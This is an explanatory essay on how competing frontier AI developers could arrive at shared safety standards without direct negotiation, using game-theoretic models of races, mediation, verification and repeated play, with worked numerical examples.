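# How rival AI developers can reach shared safety standards without negotiating directly

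## Why rival AI developers may not bargain with one another

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for the same customers, and each decides for itself how long to test a model, how tightly to secure it and whether to hold it back. A safety standard would replace some of those decisions with one stated rule on testing, security, reporting or pausing that several developers follow. Competitors who want a common rule would ordinarily negotiate one, but AI developers have reasons not to, and there are several indirect ways to reach a standard.

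A developer that spends effort on safety testing gives up some progress, a loss that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build AI of general human ability, calls the "alignment tax". A developer might accept this loss if its rivals did too, but it fears being the only one to do so. According to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*, a company that stops alone may lose years of progress and drop out of the leading group without making anyone safer.

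As of December 2026, the refusal to bargain is only partial. OpenAI confirmed in September that it, Anthropic and Google are talking directly about a shared standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds that each company has reason enough to act on its own (Thomas, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Yet Meta has signed a US government accord on AI with the same three companies. In early December the signatories accepted dates for outside auditors and internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). A company can evidently decline to coordinate with its rivals and still accept the same terms.

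### Two games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Take two developers, A and B, each deciding whether to follow a costly safety rule or skip it. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. This version is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B follows the rule | B skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
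| **A follows the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B follows the rule, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by following it and 4 by skipping it. If B skips the rule, A gets 0 by following it and 1 by skipping it. A gets 1 more by skipping in either case, and the same holds for B, so both skip and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had followed the rule. Talking does not help much, because A would skip the rule even if it were certain that B would keep its word.

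Enforcement does help. If every breach of the rule brings a penalty greater than 1, following the rule is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2 to have the same effect on a company that weighs average gains and losses.

Now change one number. Let the payoff for skipping the rule while the rival follows it fall from 4 to 2, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the company that got ahead along with everyone else. The result is a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone:

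| | B follows the rule | B skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A skips the rule** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now prefers to follow the rule if the other does, and to skip it if the other does not. Both following and both skipping are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. If A thinks that B will follow with probability *p*, following brings A an average of 3*p*, and skipping brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Following is better when *p* is above one half. A will then follow without the threat of a penalty, but it needs assurance, meaning good grounds for believing that B will follow, and B needs the same about A. They need more assurance when following alone has a worse payoff. If that payoff were −2 instead of 0, *p* would have to exceed three quarters.

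The literature disagrees about which of these games developers play, and the answer may differ from one rule to the next. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a dataset that sorts AI safety scenarios by their game structure, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Under that classification, a rule to pause training would need enforcement, while a rule to run a certain test might need little more than assurance that others will comply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out and disputes the matrix that advocates of racing have in mind, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises several risks at once, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, the payoff of 4 in the first table is too high.

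*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the game between two sides depends on four quantities: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both sides pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. In another case, called "Trust", the game is a stag hunt: both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit its pause.

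The results of such models depend heavily on the estimate of danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a worked example. In a single round, two careless players earn 2 each and two careful players earn 1 each, so there is no dilemma, because carelessness is better for both. Over the whole race, however, risk accumulates. A careful pair can expect 59 each, while a careless pair can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe out their gains. Both therefore do better by being careful once the chance of losing everything passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent. If one company put that chance at 5 per cent and another put it at 30 per cent, the first would see no reason to have a safety rule, however strict or lenient.

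In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar dependence with a different model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is high, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is, with the leader holding back to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, much as in the stag hunt. The model assumes that both firms face the same known risk, which is generous given that AI industry leaders publicly disagree about how dangerous their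 products are.

### Three reasons for refusing direct talks

Legal caution is the reason developers discuss most openly. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint commitment to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, sees no need for an antitrust waiver for his company's current talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The two positions are compatible because those talks appear to concern safety cooperation rather than a general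 slowdown.

An intermediary is any third party that carries, drafts, holds or checks the promises of parties who do not deal with each other. It could remove part of this obstacle by collecting sensitive information from each company and passing on only what the others need, so that rivals never discuss release dates or prices. But it could not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Competitors who arrange a forbidden bargain through a third party may form what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and only the state can protect them from liability for it.

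Distrust between rivals is harder to document. The public statements of September 2026 focus on the law and on whether coordination is necessary, so the case for distrust rests mostly on incentives. Developers may worry that a rival will promise restraint and then cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Developers may also doubt a rival's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would mainly benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers. Whether or not the charge is fair, a competitor could easily wonder whether a rule drafted by Anthropic would do the same.

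An intermediary can help more here, because it can inspect each company without showing the results to the others, and it can write the draft itself so that no company has to accept a rival's text. Its usefulness depends on how much access the companies give it and whether they all consider it neutral, and both conditions are hard to meet. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee but have given them less, partly to protect intellectual property. An intermediary that one company sees as a rival's ally would add to the distrust, and *The American Conservative* complains that METR, which evaluates AI models, has ties to Anthropic through one of its funders.

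Meta's view that no coordination is needed rests on a claim about the payoffs. Suppose customers abandon unreliable models and courts make careless companies pay. Following the rule might then bring a company 3 if its rival also follows it and 2 if the rival does not, while skipping the rule would bring 2 if the rival follows it and 1 if the rival does not. Each company would do best by following the rule whatever its rival did, so an agreement would add nothing. The weak point is the payoff of 2 for following the rule alone. That payoff is plausible if the rule requires a short delay that customers notice and reward, but much less plausible if it requires a long pause during which rivals pull ahead.

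An intermediary can do least about this last obstacle, because a company that sees no use for a common rule doesn't need help discussing one. The intermediary could still change the company's estimate of the payoffs by gathering evidence about the danger. It could also accept a promise that the company makes for its own reasons, without asking it to endorse coordination. Meta's signature on the government accord fits that description.

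### The indirect routes

Developers can arrive at similar rules in four ways without bargaining directly. These differ most in what protects a company that acts before it knows what the others will do.

| Route | How it works | What protects a company from being alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A third party helps the companies find terms but cannot impose them | No company has to commit itself until the terms suit all of them |
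| Parallel undertaking | Each company makes the same or a similar promise separately to the same third party | The third party can report who has signed and who complies |
| Conditional commitment | A company's promise takes effect only if named others do the same | The promise does not bind until the others join |
| Matched steps | A company acts publicly on its own and hopes that a rival will answer in kind | The first step can be small, and the company can reverse it |

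The December accord is a parallel undertaking. OpenAI matched a step by Anthropic in September 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would also bring in independent evaluators, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Companies can also combine these routes. For example, a mediator might draft a text that each company separately promises to follow if enough of the others do.

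The two games roughly show what each route can achieve. In the stag hunt, a conditional commitment ensures that A never follows the rule alone and gets 0. The worst it can get is 1, which may be all the assurance it needs. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still gain by breaking its promise once B had begun to follow the rule, so the promise also has to be enforceable. Matched steps can build assurance over time, but the only penalty they contain is that the rival can stop matching, which works only if the rival notices a breach in time.

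### What any standard has to settle

Whichever route developers take, the standard has to specify what it requires, who it covers, how compliance is verified, and what happens if a developer breaches it.

The content of a standard is the duty it imposes, such as running a test before release or reporting an incident within a set number of days. Developers who all want a common standard may still disagree about its content, because each wants it to resemble what it already does. *GT-HarmBench* links standard-setting to the battle of the sexes, a game in which both sides prefer any agreement to none but disagree about which agreement is best. Neither a penalty nor an assurance resolves that disagreement, so someone has to propose a text.

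Coverage is the list of companies and models to which the rule applies. It often includes a participation threshold, the number or set of parties that must join before the rule binds any of them. A holdout is a party whose absence lowers the value of the standard for those who join. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere have signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a 2026 international declaration, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither Google nor Meta has signed. The signatories' promise to test and report is therefore a burden that two large competitors have not accepted.

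What a shared standard can require depends on whether others can verify that a company is complying. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground nuclear tests because other states could not detect them from a distance, according to The New Indian Express. A limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors would be hard to verify for the same reason, since a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering customers' questions. Such a limit would require inspectors inside the company, while a rule about published test results might not.

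The consequence of a breach can range from bad publicity to a fine or expulsion from a group. In the first game above, it has to outweigh the gain from cheating. Developers have so far tended to leave the consequences vague. BetaKit reports that it is unclear how the Paris commitments will be enforced. Direct talks have not settled the matter either. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account from late September 2026 of the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, listed three open questions: who defines a frontier model, which companies must undergo assessment, and how the body would enforce its standards.

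## What a mediator can add, in theory

A mediator cannot impose terms, so it can help only through what the parties tell it and what it tells them. Game theorists have studied this kind of help since the 1970s, mostly for disputes between states or bargaining between buyers and sellers. They disagree about how much it can achieve, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the parties are hiding from one another.

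### Recommendations that each party wants to follow

A mediator can be useful even when nobody has a secret. Suppose developers A and B are each deciding whether to release a powerful model now or wait. A lone release is profitable, but two rushed releases would end badly for both. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's first:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
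| **A releases** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A does best by releasing if B waits and waiting if B releases. If they tossed a coin to decide who releases, each would get 4.5 on average. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, each would get about 4.7 on average.

A mediator can do better by picking at random, with equal probability, one of the three cells in which at least one developer waits. It then privately tells each developer what to do, without revealing the other's instruction. If the mediator tells A to release, A knows that B has been told to wait, so A gets 7 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If the mediator tells A to wait, B is equally likely to have been told to release or to wait, so A averages 4 by waiting and 3.5 by releasing. A therefore follows either instruction, and so does B, and each averages 5.

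The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The mediator draws recommendations for the parties with known probabilities, and each party does best to follow its own as long as the others follow theirs. In this example, the gain depends on keeping each recommendation private. If the mediator read both aloud, A would sometimes learn that both developers had been told to wait, and A would then release.

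In the 1980s Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended the idea to parties with private information. In a communication equilibrium, each party reports privately to the mediator, who responds with recommendations according to a rule that everyone knows. The rule must ensure that no party can gain by lying, disobeying, or doing both. By Myerson's revelation principle, such a rule can reproduce any equilibrium the parties could reach by talking directly. The best mediated outcome is therefore never worse than the best unmediated one, though whether it is better depends on the dispute.

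### Why blurring a message can help

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) studies the case where only one side has a secret. In AI terms, suppose developer A has discovered how much testing a new hazard needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Developer B chooses its own level of testing and wants to match the need exactly. A wants B to exceed the need by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because A would share the damage from an accident at B but not the cost of B's tests. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between B's level and the level that side wants.

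When only one side has a secret, a mediator has to add noise to be useful. Relaying A's report or cutting parts out of it would add nothing, because A could do that itself. Goltsman and colleagues note that cutting can help when both sides have secrets, since deciding what to cut may require knowing both reports.

When *b* is 1/4 and A can send only one direct message, B learns nothing, because A would always exaggerate. Goltsman and colleagues prove that a rule first proposed by Blume, Board and Kawamura is the best a mediator can use. Under this rule, for the same *b*, the mediator recommends that B test at level 1/4 if A reports a need below 1/6. If A reports a higher need, the mediator recommends 7/12 with probability 9/10 and 1/4 with probability 1/10.

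B cannot tell whether a recommendation of 1/4 came from a low report or from a high one altered by noise. The average need across both cases is 1/4, so B follows the recommendation. Without the noise, B would know that the need was below 1/6 and would test at 1/12. A developer that had found a need of 0.1 would want B to test at 0.35. It would then report a high need, because B would respond by testing at 7/12, which is closer to 0.35 than 1/12 is. The noise removes this incentive to exaggerate. B's average squared error falls from 1/12 with no information to 1/16 with the mediator. An arbitrator, whose decision would bind B, could reduce it to 1/24 by letting A choose any level up to 3/4.

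The mediator is most useful when the conflict, *b*, is moderate. If *b* is at most 1/8, two rounds of direct talk do as well as the mediator. Between 1/8 and 1/2, the mediator beats direct talk of any fixed length. Above 1/2, A's reports are no use to B, even with an arbitrator. These thresholds depend on the scale and the squared losses, so nobody could apply them to a real dispute about testing.

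### What the parties are hiding

Bargaining over a standard is harder, because each side wants the other to give way. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) gives an example in which a go-between cannot help. Two countries dispute something worth 1. Country 1 makes a single offer, which country 2 accepts or answers with war. Country 1 has a 0.4 chance of winning a war, and its cost of fighting is 0.1. Country 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which.

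Country 1 could keep 0.5 for itself, which country 2 would accept whether its cost was high or low. Or it could demand 0.9, which country 2 would accept only if its cost was high. The larger demand brings country 1 either 0.9 or the value of a war, 0.3, for an average of 0.6. Country 1 therefore demands 0.9, and war follows half the time.

If country 2 could credibly reveal a low cost, there would be no war. But a country with a high cost would make the same claim to get the better offer, whether it was talking to a mediator or to its opponent. The high-cost country lies if the mediator passes the claim on, and if the mediator withholds it, country 1 knows no more than before and demands 0.9 again. A developer that fears an unrestrained race has a similar reason to hide that fear from a mediator, since admitting it would invite harsher terms.

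Fey and Ramsay prove the point for a wide class of bargaining games. They assume that the parties are uncertain about each other's costs and can always reject a settlement. They also assume that the mediator has no information of its own, cannot check what the parties say and cannot change their payoffs. Under these conditions, the parties can reach exactly the same outcomes with a mediator as they can by talking directly, whatever the mediator's own preferences.

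The proof shows how two parties can replace the mediator. Each announces its cost and a random number, and the two random numbers together replace the mediator's lottery. If either party then departs from the result, both reject the settlement. This threat is an equilibrium because one party's acceptance is worthless once the other has refused. It is fragile, though, because two companies might well overlook a procedural breach rather than lose an agreement that suits both. The theorem therefore shows what is possible without a mediator, which may be more than companies would manage in practice. It also does not cover games with a large element of coordination, such as the release example above.

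*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming a different kind of secret. In its model, each party knows whether it is strong or weak, but its opponent does not. A party's strength affects what its opponent would get from a fight, whereas a cost of fighting affects only the party that bears it. Among developers, an unreleased model far ahead of rivals' models would be a secret about strength.

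A numerical example using their formulas shows how the mediator works. Two parties dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting reduces its value to 0.8. If a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party gets 0.6 and the weak one gets 0.2. Evenly matched parties get 0.4 each. Each party is strong with probability 0.4. A strong party that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 0.52 from fighting, so it refuses an even split, which would give it 0.5.

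The mediator hears each party in private and then applies this rule:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.6 for the strong party and 0.4 for the weak one three times in four, and an even split the fourth time |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split three times in eight, and otherwise walks out, so that conflict follows |

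A strong party that hears a proposal of an even split cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Both are equally likely, and fighting would bring it 0.6 against a weak opponent or 0.4 against a strong one. The average is 0.5, the same as an even split, so it has no reason to refuse. It would have fought if it had known that its opponent was weak. A weak party that pretends to be strong gets more from weak opponents but risks a ruinous fight with strong ones. With these numbers, it expects 0.47 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie.

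With a mediator, conflict breaks out in 10 per cent of cases. An arbitrator with full power to enforce its decisions could do no better, and Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator does as well as such an arbitrator throughout their model. If the parties instead announced their strength to each other in a single exchange, the best equilibrium in which they told the truth would lead to conflict in about 13 per cent of cases. A weak party that admitted its weakness to a strong one would then always face a demand for 0.6, and talks between two parties that both claimed to be strong would have to fail five times in six to deter bluffing. In this example, the mediator therefore reduces the chance of conflict by only about three percentage points.

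The benefit also depends on the mediator sometimes walking out when two parties both claim to be strong, even though an even split would suit both. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who cannot commit to this may do no better than direct talks. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had already objected to such models, arguing that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict would not deliberately cause one. An organisation whose purpose is to produce a safety standard would likewise find it hard to abandon a text that every company was ready to sign.

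Developers have both kinds of secret, since each knows better than its rivals how much a delay would hurt it and how far ahead its unreleased work is. On these results, confidential mediation can help more when developers are unsure who is ahead than when they are unsure how badly the others want a deal.

### Information of the mediator's own, and whether anyone believes it

Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not apply to a mediator with its own source of information. Their example is Robert Gates's 1990 mission to India and Pakistan. Gates brought American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither side would gain from fighting. They also cite an analysis of international disputes by the political scientist Burcu Savun, who estimated the chance of success at 1.4 per cent for mediators with no independent information and 39.7 per cent for those with a great deal. The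 comparison may overstate the effect of information, because she measured it by embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a mediator influence over the parties.

For developers, the equivalent would be an intermediary that can inspect models and records instead of relying on what companies tell it. But each company would still have to believe the intermediary's reports about the others, and their credibility depends on what the intermediary wants. Kydd analyses this problem with a mediator who receives an imperfect signal about whether one side will fight, and then advises the other side how much to concede. If that side believes a warning that its opponent is ready to fight, it concedes more, and the risk of conflict falls. A mediator who cares only about peace would therefore give the warning whatever the signal was, and the side receiving it, knowing this, would ignore it.

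In Kydd's model, a mediator is credible only if it is somewhat biased towards the listener. Such a mediator does not want the listener to make needless concessions, so the listener has reason to take its warnings of a fight seriously. The bias must have a limit, because a mediator more partisan than the listener itself would play down a real danger.

Suppose an evaluator tells developer A that developer B will abandon the talks unless the required tests are shortened. If A thinks the evaluator wants a signed standard almost regardless of what it says, A will discount the message. A would be more likely to believe an adviser that shared its preference for long tests. An adviser known to sympathize with A may therefore be better at persuading A than the neutral intermediary people often call for, though B would have good reason to doubt what the same adviser told it about A.

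Bias does not help with every task. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, considers a mediator who tries to persuade two parties to trust each other in a single round of dealings. A mediator who favours one side is ineffective here. To succeed, the mediator must care about the issue, have moderate preferences and not find conflict too costly. In both models, however, a mediator who wants only agreement or cooperation is not credible. An intermediary could avoid this problem by producing evidence that each company can check for itself, but that evidence might reveal what another company had disclosed in confidence.

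### Worthwhile deals that no procedure always reaches

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information limits every bargaining procedure, with or without a mediator. Suppose developer A wants to buy access to a safety test that developer B has built. Sharing the test would cost B between 0 and 1, and access is worth between 0 and 1 to A. Each knows only its own figure, and the two figures are independent. A deal is worthwhile whenever A's value exceeds B's cost.

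According to the theorem, no procedure can always complete such deals if taking part is voluntary and no outsider adds money. A will understate its value if a lower figure reduces the price, so to get an honest report, the price A pays must not depend on what A reports. To complete every worthwhile deal, A would then have to pay only B's cost. By the same reasoning, B would have to receive A's full value. Because A's value is higher than B's cost in every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to pay the difference.

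If all values and costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the best procedure with balanced payments completes a deal only when A's value exceeds B's cost by at least 1/4. That rules out 7 in every 16 worthwhile deals. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. A government willing to pay part of the price could recover some of the remaining gains.

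*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) avoids the limit by assuming that the parties do not yet know what a settlement is worth to them. The mediator goes back and forth between them, helping each party discover its own value gradually and in private, and proposes terms along the way. This procedure always allows an efficient settlement, which single-stage mediation cannot do. Developers may be unsure what a safety rule would cost them. But large companies have their own analysts, so a mediator might have little control over what they learn and when.

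### Three developers and one testing rule

A common standard often involves no payments, so the mediator has little to work with besides the questions it asks and its rule for turning the answers into a text. Suppose developers A, B and C want to agree on a minimum number of weeks of testing before release. A's ideal minimum is 8 weeks, B's is 5 and C's is 2. C would accept 3 weeks but nothing longer. A would accept any minimum from 2 weeks to at least 8, and B any from 2 to at least 5. All three have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each likes a minimum less the further it is from their ideal in either direction.

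| What the mediator asks | Rule it announces | Result if all are honest | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your ideal number of weeks | The lowest answer | 2 weeks | The rule asks nothing more of C than C already wants |
| The most weeks you would tolerate | The lowest answer | 3 weeks | C gains by answering 2 |
| Your ideal number of weeks | The middle answer | 5 weeks | C stays out |

Nobody gains by lying when the mediator asks each developer for its ideal and announces the lowest. C already gets what it wants. A and B could change the result only by answering below 2, which would move the rule further from their ideals. The drawback is that the rule is weak, and A and B cannot lengthen it.

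If the mediator asks each developer for the most it would tolerate, C can answer 2 instead of 3 and get its ideal. Keeping the answers secret does not prevent this, because 2 is C's best answer whatever the others say.

Using the middle answer, or median, also encourages honesty as long as everyone has to accept the result. A cannot raise the median by asking for 20 weeks, and C cannot lower it by asking for none. But the standard is voluntary, and C leaves. A and B then have a 5-week rule that does not bind their competitor, and either might decide it is no longer worth keeping.

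The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that many other honest rules exist for single-peaked preferences. The mediator can add fixed votes of its own before it hears the answers, then take the median of all the votes. If it adds two votes for 3 weeks, the five votes are 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8, and the median is 3. C cannot lower the median by claiming a lower ideal, and it accepts the result because 3 weeks is within its tolerance.

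This is a better outcome than any in the table, but the mediator had to choose 3 without relying on C's word. C would have left if the mediator had fixed its votes at 4, and the rule would have been half a week shorter than necessary if it had fixed them at 2.5. The mediator therefore needs its own evidence of what C would accept, for example from C's past release schedules.

### What the models assume away

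The most useful mediators in these models keep secrets perfectly and follow a rule that all parties know and trust. The parties also have to settle on the equilibrium the theorist has chosen, and experiments are needed to test whether people do. A developer considering a real intermediary would have to worry about leaks and whether the intermediary was applying the rule it had described. This is hard to check when recommendations are random, because a single unwelcome proposal might be due to bad luck or favouritism.

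The models also fix who the parties are and how likely each kind of party is. Small errors in these probabilities can matter. In the example based on Hörner and colleagues, if the chance of a strong opponent were 0.5 instead of 0.4, a strong party would accept an even split and the mediator would never have a reason to walk out. Most of the results concern only two parties. Among frontier developers, an uninvited company might catch up during the talks, and C, which would tolerate 3 weeks of testing, might accept only 2 if a newcomer did none.

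Finally, in these models a deal is usually complete once it is accepted, as when a country takes possession of its agreed share of a territory. But a developer that accepts a 3-week testing rule still has to follow it at every release, when a rival may be close behind and a shorter test might go unnoticed. A mediator that only helped to find the terms can't make the developer comply.

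## When developers keep a standard without a contract, in theory

If no court will enforce a testing rule, each developer has to find the rule worth following at every release. Game theorists usually explain why it would by pointing to later consequences, since a developer that breaks the rule may lead its rivals to stop following it too. How much that matters to the developer depends on how soon the rivals notice and whether they can still respond.

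### How quickly rivals notice a breach

Suppose developers A and B each choose in every period, for example every quarter, whether to hold back or race. Each earns 3 a period if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that secretly races while the other holds back earns 5 a period until the other finds out, which takes *k* periods. After that, both race for ever.

A company values immediate profits more than distant ones. Its discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The factor is lower for impatient companies and for companies that expect the rivalry to end soon. When profits are weighted by this factor, restraint averages 3 a period. Cheating brings 5 in each of the first *k* periods, which have a total weight of 1 − *δᵏ*, and 1 in each later period, which together have a weight of *δᵏ*. Cheating averages 5 − 4*δᵏ*, so restraint is at least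 as good when *δᵏ* is one half or more.

If B detects A's breach after one period, A needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep the rule. If detection takes four periods, A needs about 0.84. A company with a discount factor of 0.8 would comply if B could detect a breach within three periods, but cheat if detection took four. B cannot make up for slow detection with a harsher penalty, because permanent racing is already the worst it can do. But an inspector who cut the delay from four periods to two would lower the required discount factor from 0.84 to 0.71.

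Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If A expects B to race from the start, A will race too. Carrying out the threat to race would also hurt B as much as A. After cheating is discovered, both would earn more by returning to restraint, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. B could also mistake an unusually good model from A for evidence of cheating and abandon a rule that A was still following.

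### A race that somebody can win

The punishment in this example works because the cheat and its victim remain equals, which a decisive lead would change. Suppose that, with probability *q*, the cheat gets so far ahead before discovery that its rival's response no longer hurts it and it keeps earning 5 every period. Restraint then requires *δᵏ*(1 − *q*) to be at least one half. If *q* is one quarter, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when detection takes one period, and from 0.84 to 0.90 when it takes four. If *q* is one half or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain restraint.

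A known finishing date is even worse for cooperation, because nobody can punish a breach in the last period, so both developers race in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain finishing date avoids this problem, but it lowers the discount factor. Developers who believe that the first company to automate AI research will win for good therefore have much less reason to fear retaliation than companies that expect to compete for decades.

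### When profit is reason enough to slow down

Companies also have a reason to hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when this is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit, with no government involved. As described earlier, they find that the firms race when risk is low, pace when it is high, and may do either in between. The boundaries between these cases are simple to interpret if the risk is constant whenever the leading firm is above the safety threshold.

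Let a firm's profit grow at rate *α* when it races and shrink at rate *β* when its rival races. Let safety advance at a fraction *g* of top speed, so a firm gives up 1 − *g* of its speed to keep pace with safety. If both firms keep pace with safety, each loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in profit growth, because it gives up some of its own progress but also loses less to its rival's. When the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), either firm can do better by racing whatever the other does, and no threat can deter it. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − *g*)*α*. When the risk is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

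For example, suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit at 50 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 30 per cent, that safety advances at half of top speed, and that firms discount future profit at 30 per cent a year. The boundaries are then risks of 10 and 25 per cent a year. Between them, the firms can sustain pacing if each expects any departure to set off a permanent race, but this works only if they notice a departure in time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, and they derive the longest deployment lag that pacing can survive. With these illustrative numbers, their formula gives the following results:

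| Risk of disaster above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 8 per cent | None, because both firms race |
| 12 per cent | About 8 months |
| 15 per cent | About 22 months |
| 20 per cent | About 4.6 years |
| 30 per cent | Any lag |

Some of these lags are long, partly because a hidden lead in this model raises profit but never decides the race. Firms can shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company, such as METR's, could do this.

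Between the boundaries, a firm may still refuse to slow down first. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 times its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 times if it slows down first and its rival never does. That loss of only 1.5 per cent is enough to keep it racing, even though two firms that are level would both earn more by pacing.

Pacing also fails if the leader is already so far above the threshold that it would rather keep racing than pause for as long as safety requires. The model also assumes that safety progress doesn't speed up when firms pause or slow down when they cut their safety budgets. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they may race at risks that the public would find intolerable.

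A firm in this model can resume racing at any moment, so a pause is weak evidence of what it will do later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that each decision to stop is final. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology in any equilibrium. At that level, a firm whose rival has stopped for good would rather stop too than take more risk for more profit. The rival knows this, so it can stop first without fearing that the other will continue.

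This result depends on firms learning quickly that a rival has stopped. If the news arrives only after a long delay, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. Faster news rules out endless racing but tempts each firm to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If firms also suspect that a rival might never stop, a modest improvement in detection can do harm by reducing what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only much faster detection restores it.

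### How strongly a prize speeds up the race

In both of these models, profit changes gradually with capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a commercial prize that only one company wins. Three developers each choose once what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The period modelled runs from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain. Much of the calibration comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

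Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a developer accepted it. Under a rule that bound all three developers, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would be enough, which is the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A developer deciding alone would require about 8.3 per cent: the same 0.25 for waiting, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and about 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

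| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule binds all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

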